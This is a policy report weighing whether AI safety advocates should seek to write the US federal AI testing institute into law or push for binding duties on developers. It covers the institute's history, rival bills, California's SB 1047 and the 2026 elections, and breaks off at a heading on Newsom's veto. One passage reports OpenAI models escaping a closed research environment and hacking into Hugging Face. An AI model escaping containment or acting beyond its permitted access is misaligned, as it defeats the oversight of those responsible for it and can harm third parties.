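# Whether AI safety advocates should push to write a voluntary testing institute into law or press for binding requirements

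## The institute, the mandates and the choice between them

The United States has a small federal office that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous capabilities, but no general federal law requires AI companies to submit to those tests. Since 2023, safety advocates (the groups and individuals who lobby for policy against severe risks from AI) have asked Congress to write the office into law, which would make it permanent but leave its testing voluntary. They have also asked Congress and the states to impose binding duties on developers, as California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have done. Both campaigns draw on the same limited money, staff time and attention from legislators, so advocates have to decide which to put first and how much effort to give each.

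### What the institute does

The Department of Commerce announced the office in November 2023, days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. It placed the office inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which does measurement science and writes technical standards but does not regulate companies. The Department of Commerce (2023) wanted the office to help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of AI models, work on ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and give researchers environments for testing new risks. A year later the department also had a consortium of about 280 members working on AI safety.

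The office began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the autumn of 2026, after President Trump ordered agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their writing, a change covered in Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*. In this report, "the institute" refers to the office under all three names.

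Most of the institute's influence comes from agreements with the companies that build the most capable models. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first two in August 2024. The institute receives their major new models before and after public release, and planned to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. By then the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can measure what a model is able to do even where the public version might refuse. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some of the work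 can happen in classified settings.

The tests concentrate on a few dangers. The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) named cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and added comparisons between American systems and those of adversaries. The institute also writes guidelines and helps industry develop standards, which companies may adopt or ignore.

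It does all this on very little money. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) put its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article of July 2026, arrived at roughly $15 million for the year by adding half of a two-year federal loan. (Transformer covers AI policy, and its main funder is the grantmaker Coefficient Giving.)

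### What it cannot do

No law requires a developer to sign an agreement or hand over a model. The institute cannot delay a release to finish a test, and it cannot fine anyone. Transformer points out that neither the companies nor other federal agencies have to act on the institute's findings.

The federal government has some power to stop a model, but the institute has no share in it. In 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to block two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The institute seems to have tested the technology only days before it went offline, and its director reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do, but in Transformer's account the institute's evaluations had little effect on what happened. A contest among presidential advisers and cabinet members settled the matter.

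President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, kept the system voluntary. It directed agencies to design a framework through which developers could give the government access to certain powerful models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), rather than the institute, decides which models the framework covers. The order rules out reading the framework as authority for "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The White House finalized the framework in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

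### Why a missing statute matters

Congress never voted to create the institute. Biden's order and a decision inside the Commerce Department created it, and officials who set up an office on their own authority can also redirect or close it. Two days after the 2024 presidential election, the Center for AI Policy warned in *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute* that "simple department-level action" would be enough to change the institute's scope or end it.

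Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The institute outlived the order because the Commerce Department chose to keep it. Officials have since changed a good deal about it without asking Congress:

- In April 2026 the department dropped its choice of director, the former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher Collin Burns, while he was still going through onboarding, and picked Chris Fall instead, as The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) reported.
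- In June officials told the institute to stop publishing its reviews of AI models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed this from the Wall Street Journal, which relied on unnamed sources. A Republican senator, Ted Budd of North Carolina, took the reports seriously enough to ask the White House to let publication resume, in a letter that forms part of the Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026).
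- By November Fall had resigned and the institute had no permanent director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its leaders had recently received a request to report informally to an office of the White House.

An act of Congress is harder to undo, since only another act can repeal it. But a statute may not have prevented the events on this list, because Congress can create an office and still let the executive choose its director and decide what it publishes.

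To **codify** the institute means to establish it by act of Congress, since it now exists only by executive decision. Proposals to do so go back at least to April 2024, the date of the *Future of AI Innovation Act* (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2024). A more recent example is H.R. 8516, a House bill that would direct the head of NIST to establish a "Center for AI Standards and Innovation". In the text on Bill Sponsor, a website that reproduces legislation, that instruction begins "Subject to the availability of appropriations". This condition is important because it makes the instruction depend on available funding.

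Congress funds programmes in two steps. An **authorization** is a law that creates a body or programme and permits spending on it. An **appropriation** is a separate yearly act that provides the money. The codification bill that the House Science Committee advanced in June 2026 would authorize $20 million a year for the institute from 2027 to 2032, while Congress had appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Authorization does not guarantee an appropriation, so a codified institute could exist in law without money to hire anyone.

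### Mandates and state law

A **mandate** is a legal duty on AI developers, backed by penalties, such as testing, reporting, auditing or submitting a model for review. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that Congress had enacted no broad regulatory authority over AI as of June 2025. The federal mandates under discussion in late 2026 were still proposals. Most of them concern frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Bills usually identify these companies by the computation used in training, commonly with a threshold of 10^26 operations.

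The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November 2026 by Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, would require developers to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release. The NSA would have 30 days to review the model and could extend the review by another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* contrasts these terms with the voluntary framework of the June order. The bill makes the NSA the reviewer, so a mandate need not depend on the institute.

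Other proposals would require less or much more. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey, describes two of them. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would require incident reports and independent audits and would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until a new federal safety agency exists.

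States can impose mandates too, unless federal law overrides them, which is called **preemption**. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft bill that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the draft would also have codified existing federal AI programmes, and Roll Call lists the institute among them. Advocates who wanted the institute in law therefore faced a bill that combined it with limits on what states could do.

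How much state law a federal law displaces depends on its form. A federal **ceiling** bars states from going further than Congress has gone. The June draft would have set a three-year ceiling on the state laws it covered. A federal **floor** sets a minimum and lets stricter state laws stand. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act as a floor in November, so that it would override only state laws weaker than itself. It adds that Obernolte, her co-author on the bill, had not signed on to the changes.

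### The advocates and what they disagree about

Six organisations recur in the dispute.

- Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is a nonprofit that lobbies on emerging technologies. Its president, Brad Carson, greeted the renaming of 2025 as a continuation of the institute's core mission and urged lawmakers to supply "sufficient resources and authority", according to MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.
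- Encode, a group that began as a youth movement, co-sponsored SB 1047.
- The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, also a co-sponsor of SB 1047, is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco.
- The Future of Life Institute organised the open letter of March 2023 that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems.
- The Center for AI Policy lobbied Congress from Washington for federal safety legislation.
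- ControlAI, which started in London, campaigns among legislators for binding limits on the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

Most of these groups can't be sorted into a camp for the institute and a camp for mandates. The Future of Life Institute's policy team, for example, wanted a voluntary testing institute that left room for regulation later. Its *US AI Safety Institute codification (FAIIA vs. AIARA)* (2024) compares two bills and welcomes the statutory footing that both would have given the testing institute. But it objects strongly to a clause in one bill that would have stopped the government from using information a company gave voluntarily to regulate that company.

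Codification also has supporters who are not safety advocates. In July 2024 fifty groups signed a letter asking the Senate Commerce Committee to authorize the institute. The Federation of American Scientists (2024) presented it together with ARI and the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association. Obernolte argued at a hearing in January 2026 that it was unhealthy for each new administration to start a new agency, and Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, agreed that codifying the institute was important. However, MeriTalk reported that Kratsios wanted it to concentrate on technical standards, which is a narrower job than many safety advocates have in mind.

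Advocates can want both laws and still disagree about which to pursue first and how much effort to give each. Those who would *codify first* think advocates should get the institute into law before they work on mandates. Those who would put *mandates first* think advocates should push for binding duties now, even if the institute has to wait. Others would run both campaigns together. The choice affects ordinary decisions, such as which request to raise first with a senator's staff, or whether to support a bill that makes the institute permanent but overrides state laws.

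The November 2026 elections changed the odds for both aims. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues, and take control in January 2027. Hearings and votes on mandates are now much more likely, but that alone does not make a law likely, because most Senate bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster and Trump can veto any bill that passes. A codification bill faces the same obstacles, but it starts with a unanimous committee vote and a White House official on record in its favour.

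### Timeline

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| November 2023 | The Department of Commerce announces the US AI Safety Institute within NIST |
| April 2024 | Senators introduce the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would codify the institute |
| 29 August 2024 | NIST announces testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI |
| 29 September 2024 | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes California's SB 1047 |
| 20 January 2025 | President Trump revokes Biden's executive order on AI |
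| 3 June 2025 | The Department of Commerce renames the institute CAISI |
| 1 July 2025 | The Senate votes 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill |
| 5 May 2026 | NIST announces testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which sets up a voluntary testing framework |
| 25 June 2026 | The House Science Committee unanimously advances a bill to codify the institute |
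| 3 November 2026 | Democrats win majorities in both chambers of the next Congress |
| 10 November 2026 | Gottheimer and Lawler introduce the American AI Security Act |
| 1 December 2026 | Senate Democrats re-elect Chuck Schumer as their leader |

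## The case for codifying the institute first

The case for putting codification first is mainly about staff. A government that wants to judge AI models needs people who can test them, and such people are hard to hire. Legislators, trade associations and safety groups have made parts of the argument since 2024, in letters, hearings and press releases. Put together, it goes like this:

1. Testing advanced models for dangerous capabilities takes skilled people who work for the government.
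2. An office needs years to recruit those people and to learn how to do the work well.
3. An office that Congress never authorized can disappear before it gets that far.
4. Congress can pass a bill for a voluntary institute even while it can't agree on binding rules.
5. If Congress passes a mandate later, someone will have to run it, and an experienced institute could do so.

Someone who accepts all five steps would work on codification now and turn to mandates once the institute is secure.

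### The argument about capacity

At least one prominent supporter of mandates agrees that the government needs its own testers. According to MeriTalk, Josh Gottheimer, whose bill would make reviews compulsory, said in November 2026 that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. In *How Does FAIIA Compare to AIARA?*, a Future of Life Institute comparison of two codification bills, Tsalidis and Klein (2024) argue that a government body can run tests that companies are unlikely to run in-house, and without a company's conflicts of interest.

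Recruiting the testers is difficult. Michael Kratsios, the White House science official who had backed codification in January 2026, told a House hearing in July that people with the right skills could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted an organisation able to bring them into government for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Because people on tours of duty leave, the office has to retain the methods and experience, which is a reason to want an office that lasts.

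There is less evidence that building expertise takes years. Tsalidis and Klein preferred one of the 2024 bills partly because its hiring provisions ran until 2035, which would give the institute longer to build that expertise. But they also note that the British institute started with more than 30 technical staff and £100 million. A well-funded government can apparently assemble a team fairly quickly, so the American delay may have as much to do with money as with the lack of a statute.

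In the summer of 2024, the institute seemed in immediate danger of disappearing. The Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, and MeriTalk reported some doubt about whether the institute would last beyond the end of the year. Officials had the power to close the institute but chose not to, and it outlived the order.

Obernolte has called the institute's model evaluations "essential in creating a regulatory toolbox for our sectoral regulators", the agencies that already supervise particular industries (MeriTalk, *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*). In his view, the institute would work out how to measure models, and regulators with legal powers would use the measurements to run any later mandate.

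Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat and lead sponsor of the first Senate codification bill, has since proposed a more direct link. Under her October 2026 plan, described in MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, NIST would write standards for AI systems capable of catastrophic harm, government and independent experts would test the systems continuously, and developers would have to give qualified testers access. An experienced institute inside NIST would be well placed to help. But Gottheimer's bill gives its reviews to the NSA, so advocates who build up the institute can't be sure Congress will give it this work.

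### What the bills would create

Three bills show how Congress might codify the institute. All of them keep testing voluntary and give the institute no enforcement power. They differ in how much testing they would set up and what the government could do with the results.

Cantwell and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, introduced the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (U.S. Congress, 2024) in April 2024. The heading of its first title begins with "Voluntary". Under the version that Tsalidis and Klein examined, the institute would assess AI systems and support red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses). It would also publish tools for protecting models from tampering, work on ways to detect AI-generated content, and issue best practices that companies would be free to ignore.

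The Senate bill would also create testbeds, shared environments where government, companies and researchers can test AI systems. NIST, the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation would set them up in partnership with the national laboratories. Testbed staff would develop repeatable automated tests, work out how much computing power the tests need, and look for autonomous hacking ability and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Companies that sell foundation models (large general-purpose models) could enter them in a voluntary test programme.

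The sponsors also promoted the bill as a science and competitiveness measure, with prize competitions, public datasets and testbeds for discovering new materials. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, recommended it partly as a way to detect fentanyl and improve border security, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper, Blackburn Introduce Bill*. Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell reintroduced the bill on 26 February 2026 with the institute's new name, keeping the voluntary standards and the testbeds. Young's office presented the new version as reflecting President Trump's AI Action Plan in *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026).

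In the House, Obernolte and three colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (U.S. Congress, 2024) on 9 September 2024. Its "Center for AI Advancement and Reliability" would run evaluations, research how to measure AI safety, develop voluntary best practices and help federal agencies reduce AI risks. The bill had no testbed programme. It would require NIST to set up the centre only "subject to the availability of appropriations", the same condition as in H.R. 8516.

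Obernolte's current bill is the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which the House Science Committee approved unanimously in June 2026. The 16 June text would give the Commerce Department 60 days to establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation". Its director would set up a process for voluntary agreements with developers and evaluate frontier models for cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, in classified settings where necessary. The director would also evaluate models from foreign adversaries and publish a definition of frontier systems based on their capabilities. A later mandate could use that definition.

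The 2026 bill would also include the institute's director in any White House process on AI policy that involves several agencies, and let the director send recommendations straight to the National Security Council. That might have helped earlier in 2026, when the institute's evaluations apparently had little effect on the decision to block two Anthropic models. The bill would let the Commerce Secretary order a study of what further authority the institute should have, but doesn't require one. Like Obernolte's 2024 bill, it has no testbed programme. The much longer draft that he and Lori Trahan circulated in June did include one, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

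| | Future of AI Innovation Act (2024) | AI Advancement and Reliability Act (2024) | AI Security and Innovation Act (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Testbed programme | Yes, for seven years | No | No |
| Limit on hiring | 30 staff, until 2035 | 15 staff, until 2029 | 15 technical experts hired outside the usual civil-service rules; no limit on other staff |
| Use of a company's information | Only the company and the institute may see confidential material | Federal and state governments may not use it to regulate that company | Federal, state, local and tribal governments may not use it to regulate that company |
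| When the institute's authorization ends | No end date | Six years after enactment | Five years after enactment |

Tsalidis and Klein judged the Senate bill slightly the better of the two 2024 bills, mainly because it gave more detail about what the institute would do and included the testbeds. They would have preferred Congress to combine the two. They thought the staff limits in both were far too low, since similar bodies usually need 50 to 75 people. They also worried about the wording on testing, because an institute that spends its time "supporting" other people's red-teaming could end up without the capacity to test models itself.

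The Senate bill would have set up a foundation to collect private donations for NIST's work, and Tsalidis and Klein feared that corporate donors would gain influence over the institute's research. The bill would also have excluded China from the international partnerships it created, whereas they wanted the director to be able to hold technical talks with China on critical safety issues. The 2026 bill would likewise bar the institute from working with a counterpart in a foreign adversary.

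Their strongest objection was to the House bill's rule on information, which the 2026 bill repeats. Suppose a developer voluntarily gives the institute an unreleased model and internal test results showing that the model can help someone make a biological weapon. Under the 2026 bill, no level of American government could use that information to regulate the developer's related activities. The wording is unclear on whether this would also cover what the institute's own testers discovered.

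The rule gives companies a reason to cooperate, because they can share a model without handing evidence to a regulator. But it is hard to reconcile with the claim that codification prepares the way for mandates, because a regulator would have to collect the same information again under separate powers. Congress could repeal the rule when it passed a mandate, but a state legislature passing its own mandate could not.

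### Who asked Congress to pass them

Two coalition letters supported codification in 2024. The first went to the leaders of the Senate Commerce Committee in July, two days before the vote on the Cantwell-Young bill. By the committee's count, more than 45 organisations had signed it. The committee's *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute* quotes the letter's main argument, that the United States risked losing its lead to countries already working on AI standards and testbeds. The signatories asked for "appropriate authorization" so that the institute could develop its tools with confidence.

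The second letter went to the party leaders of both chambers on 21 October 2024, two weeks before the presidential election. Its signatories asked Congress to agree on a final version of the House and Senate bills and pass it before the session ended. They wanted an institute with the resources to do research and test models before release. The copy that SIIA (2024), a software trade association, published has 66 names.

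Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Lockheed Martin, Palantir and the National Retail Federation all signed the October letter. The safety groups that signed include Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Center for AI Policy, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode (then called Encode Justice). Encode and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund had co-sponsored SB 1047, which Governor Newsom had vetoed three weeks earlier. The Future of Life Institute and ControlAI did not sign.

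In their letter, the signatories appealed to innovation, national security and American influence over international standards. They didn't mention catastrophic risk, the main concern of many safety advocates. The advocates had found a request that AI companies would support, and they worded it so that those companies could sign.

The House bill drew a similar mix of supporters. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI endorsed it alongside Americans for Responsible Innovation, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024). The Center for AI Policy also wrote in *CAIP Welcomes Useful AI Bills From House SS&T Committee* (2024) that it "strongly endorses" the bill.

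### Why neither 2024 bill became law

Both bills got through committee quickly. The Senate Commerce Committee approved its bill by voice vote on 31 July 2024. The House Science Committee did the same with Obernolte's bill on 11 September, two days after he introduced it, according to Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science Space and Technology Committee*.

The most visible opponent in the Senate was Ted Cruz of Texas, then the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee. He objected to the institute's origins in Biden's executive order and to the kinds of risk NIST was studying. He pointed to a NIST document that listed misinformation, environmental effects and "systemic biases" among the dangers of generative AI. According to MeriTalk, he complained that the bill would make permanent a "radical AI Safety Institute" controlled by White House officials and people from large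 technology companies.

Cruz offered several amendments against the executive order without success. One that passed would have told federal agencies to keep certain ideas about race and sex out of their AI policies. Tsalidis and Klein thought this could stop the institute from researching political bias in AI systems, so the amendment made the bill less attractive to some of its supporters.

After the committee votes, the sponsors still needed floor time, which is scarce at the end of a session. They hoped to attach the bill to legislation that Congress had to pass. Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* reports that it was not included in the annual defence policy bill, amid pushback from a few Senate Republicans, including Cruz. The U.S. Congress record shows that Cantwell formally reported the bill to the full Senate on 18 December, about two weeks before the session ended.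 By then Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, was a cosponsor. The bill expired with that Congress, as did Obernolte's.

This history weakens the claim that a voluntary bill can pass. The 2024 bills had sponsors from both parties and the support of the largest AI companies, and they imposed no duties on developers. Resistance from a few senators apparently still kept codification out of the defence bill.

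The 2026 bill has followed a similar path so far. By mid-September, neither it nor the other AI bills approved by the House Science Committee had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Obernolte called it "a frustratingly slow process" and suggested combining the pieces into one bill for a vote in December. In late November he still hoped the House would pass the wider package before the new Congress met on 3 January 2027, according to *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. If Congress doesn't act by then, the sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills.

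They would do so under better conditions in one respect, because the Democratic majority will take the Commerce Committee chair from Cruz in January and Cantwell could get it back. She may then be the senator best placed to pass a codification bill, but she now wants a framework that goes well beyond codification and includes required audits and incident reports.

### The objection that the bills bind nobody

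Committees may have approved these bills so easily because the bills require so little of companies. Developers could endorse any of them while giving up almost nothing, since they would decide whether to hand over a model and what to do about the findings. Tsalidis and Klein, who supported codification, expected the reliance on voluntary cooperation to limit how well either version of the institute could work. Gottheimer goes further and argues that voluntary testing can't substitute for government oversight.

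The June 2026 committee vote gives this objection some support. Obernolte offered amendments to remove the limit of 15 technical experts and to raise the institute's budget, then withdrew both. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, a Texas Republican, said members should authorize the institute "in a manner that does not undermine future progress on the bill", according to Roll Call. Members from both parties wanted a better-funded institute, but they postponed the question and unanimously advanced a smaller one.

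Voluntary measures may also no longer be the only ones that can attract this kind of agreement. Saxena reports that Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, said in September 2026 that disclosure and outside audits already had support from both large developers and safety advocates. If he is right, advocates could get some binding duties passed with roughly the same coalition. But support for a general idea tends to shrink once a bill includes definitions and penalties.

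Supporters of codification can reply that the institute's testing capacity is worth having even if no mandate follows. The institute can test public models without the developer's cooperation. It has already published an evaluation of the Chinese AI system DeepSeek, as MeriTalk noted, and an American mandate would probably do little to make a Chinese company submit its models before release. Voluntary agreements also give testers access to some American models before release, which is better than having no access while Congress debates mandates.

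Gottheimer's own bill gives another reason to build capacity. Developers could go ahead whenever the government missed a deadline, so an agency with too few skilled reviewers would let models go out without the review the law required. A mandate with deadlines like these needs trained staff from the day it takes effect.

These are good arguments for having an institute, but weaker ones for codifying it first. The institute had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 without a statute, and the current bill doesn't guarantee it any additional staff. A mandate could also include its own hiring provisions. Codifying first makes the most sense if a mandate is several years away and the institute would use those years to train people. If Congress might pass a mandate in 2027, advocates could instead try to write the institute's staff and duties into the same bill.

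## The case for pressing for mandates first

The institute's main weakness is that companies can ignore it. People who want mandates first think advocates should work on duties that companies can't ignore, even if that leaves the institute without a statute for some years. Their argument has four premises:

1. The developers who most need testing can decline it.
2. A company doesn't have to change a release because of a finding that has no legal force.
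3. Competition leads companies to weaken or drop their voluntary promises.
4. Legislators will pass only a few AI laws, so advocates should ask for laws that bind.

### Why voluntary testing may fail

On 2 June 2026, the day Trump signed his AI executive order, Josh Gottheimer called it a step in the right direction but complained that its "purely voluntary nature lacks real teeth" (*Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026). He acknowledged that "good actors" had worked with the government after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, but he did not trust that such cooperation would always be the norm.

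Suppose two companies are about to release models. One has tested its model carefully and expects a good result, while the other has rushed and suspects that its model could help someone attack a water system. The careful company risks little by letting government testers in, but the careless one has an obvious reason to refuse. Voluntary testing could therefore cover many models and still miss the most dangerous one.

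American developers have cooperated more than one would expect from this argument. Five large companies had signed agreements with the institute by May 2026, though Meta had not. But these companies can leave at any time, and they have the most reason to leave when a test is likely to go badly.

An agreement also doesn't prevent accidents. In July 2026, after almost two years of working with the institute, OpenAI disclosed that two of its most advanced models had escaped a closed research environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The disclosure led members of Congress to push harder for compulsory incident reports and testing before deployment, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The incident is better evidence for the reports than for the testing, because the models escaped during research and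 a review before release might have come too late to stop them.

Companies can ignore the institute's findings, but the government has other ways to stop a model. In 2026, the White House restricted advanced models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. Supporters of mandates can reply that these restrictions came abruptly and that a contest among the president's advisers decided at least one case. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, wants the government to have "the clear authority and process" for shutting down a dangerous system. A statute could specify in advance what would trigger an order and who could give it.

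Competition also gives each company a reason to relax its standards if it expects the others to do so, because a company that delays a model to fix a flaw may lose customers to a rival that releases on time. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down. He promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators continuing access to its work without waiting for anyone else, but other parts of his plan needed coordination across the industry and among governments, according to an Associated Press report in New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly made the same promise about evaluators, so voluntary promises can spread. But admitting evaluators hurts a company much less than falling behind its rivals. A legal duty would make it easier for a company to slow down, because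 its American competitors would have to follow the same rule.

The premise about scarce attention is partly about timing, since advocates who put mandates first want to use legislators' interest to pursue binding rules before it fades. After the Mythos announcement in April 2026, senior officials considered a mandatory system modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, as Charlie Bullock recounted in Lawfare. The White House settled on a voluntary programme led by the NSA. Legislators' interest rose again in the autumn. More than half of the voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, and members of both parties started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House, as Lau and colleagues reported.

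This premise is the hardest to defend. Time spent on a mandate that fails is also lost, and Congress has been slow even with modest bills. Representative Sam Liccardo said in September that he hadn't seen "a serious AI bill come to the floor yet", according to Saxena. The argument holds only if a mandate has a reasonable chance of passing, or if the campaign for one makes a later law more likely.

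ControlAI thinks advocates should ask legislators plainly for binding limits. In its view, many legislators have never heard the case for such limits from anyone who believes it, so nobody can know that they would refuse. If advocates ask only for a small voluntary office, a legislator might reasonably conclude that the danger is small too. But a legislator takes little political risk by expressing support at a meeting, and much more by voting against a large local employer.

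### What SB 1047 would have required

The best-known attempt to turn this argument into law was California's SB 1047. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced it in February 2024. Encode, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Economic Security California Action sponsored it, which in California means they helped develop the bill and campaigned for it. Wiener presented it as a "commonsense measure" that would codify promises large AI companies had already made, according to ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*.

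The final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) covered only very expensive models. Until 2027, a new model would have been covered only if it both used more than 10^26 operations of training computation and cost more than $100 million in computing. The bill also covered companies that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have set the computation thresholds, but the dollar amounts would have changed only with inflation.

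The duties concerned "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. It also included harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight, if the same act by a person would be a serious crime. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

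A developer's duties started before training and continued after release:

- **Before training**, the developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, and be able to shut it down completely. It also had to write a safety and security protocol that explained how it would test the model and when it would shut it down. The public would have seen a redacted copy, and the state attorney general could ask for the full one.
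- **Before release**, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, and record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.
- **After release**, the developer had to file a signed statement of compliance within 30 days and every year after that. It had to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and from 2026 it had to hire an independent auditor each year.

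The bill would also have protected employees, including those of contractors, who reported violations or serious risks. It would have required companies that rented out large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and to be able to shut down the computers those customers were using.

SB 1047 let a developer judge its own model and release it without government testing or permission. The attorney general could sue if the developer had not taken reasonable care. The largest fines were for violations that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. These fines could reach 10 percent of the value of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30 percent for later ones. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the limits would be $10 million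 and $30 million. The attorney general could also seek damages, or a court order to make a company comply.

The bill relied partly on the institute for the details of good practice. It required developers to consider the institute's guidance and California's auditing rules to be consistent with it. This counts against the view that writing the institute into law can wait. If the Commerce Department had closed the institute in 2025, the bill's duties would have remained, but developers and auditors would have lost one of the main sources of advice on how to meet them.

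### The amendments and the vote

Legislators amended SB 1047 several times, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* dates the last two sets of amendments to 19 and 22 August 2024. These changes, some of which Anthropic had suggested, made the bill considerably milder. Earlier versions required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe, while the final one required reasonable care, a more familiar legal standard. The amendments removed the attorney general's power to seek large fines before a violation had caused harm or an imminent threat. They also removed the threat of perjury charges for false statements to the state.

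The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) shows that the bill had included a state oversight body since at least March. An August amendment replaced a planned new regulatory division with a nine-member Board of Frontier Models inside an existing agency. The board would have approved the agency's rules but would not have tested models.

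Anthropic concluded that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though it still found parts "concerning or ambiguous", according to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California's contentious AI safety bill* (2024). Much of the technology industry remained opposed. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) reports that the bill would have set a de facto national standard, because Congress had passed nothing similar, and that companies lobbied intensely to stop it. If Wiener was right that the bill mostly wrote existing promises into law, the lobbying suggests that companies cared a great deal about keeping those promises voluntary, though they may also have feared lawsuits and separate rules in every state.

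The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved the final version by 30 to 9 the next day, according to a copy of Wikipedia's article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. FastDemocracy's page of the same title also records 48 votes in favour in the Assembly. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. To override him, legislators would have needed two-thirds of each house, which is 54 votes in the Assembly, six more than the bill had received.

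### Newsom's reasons

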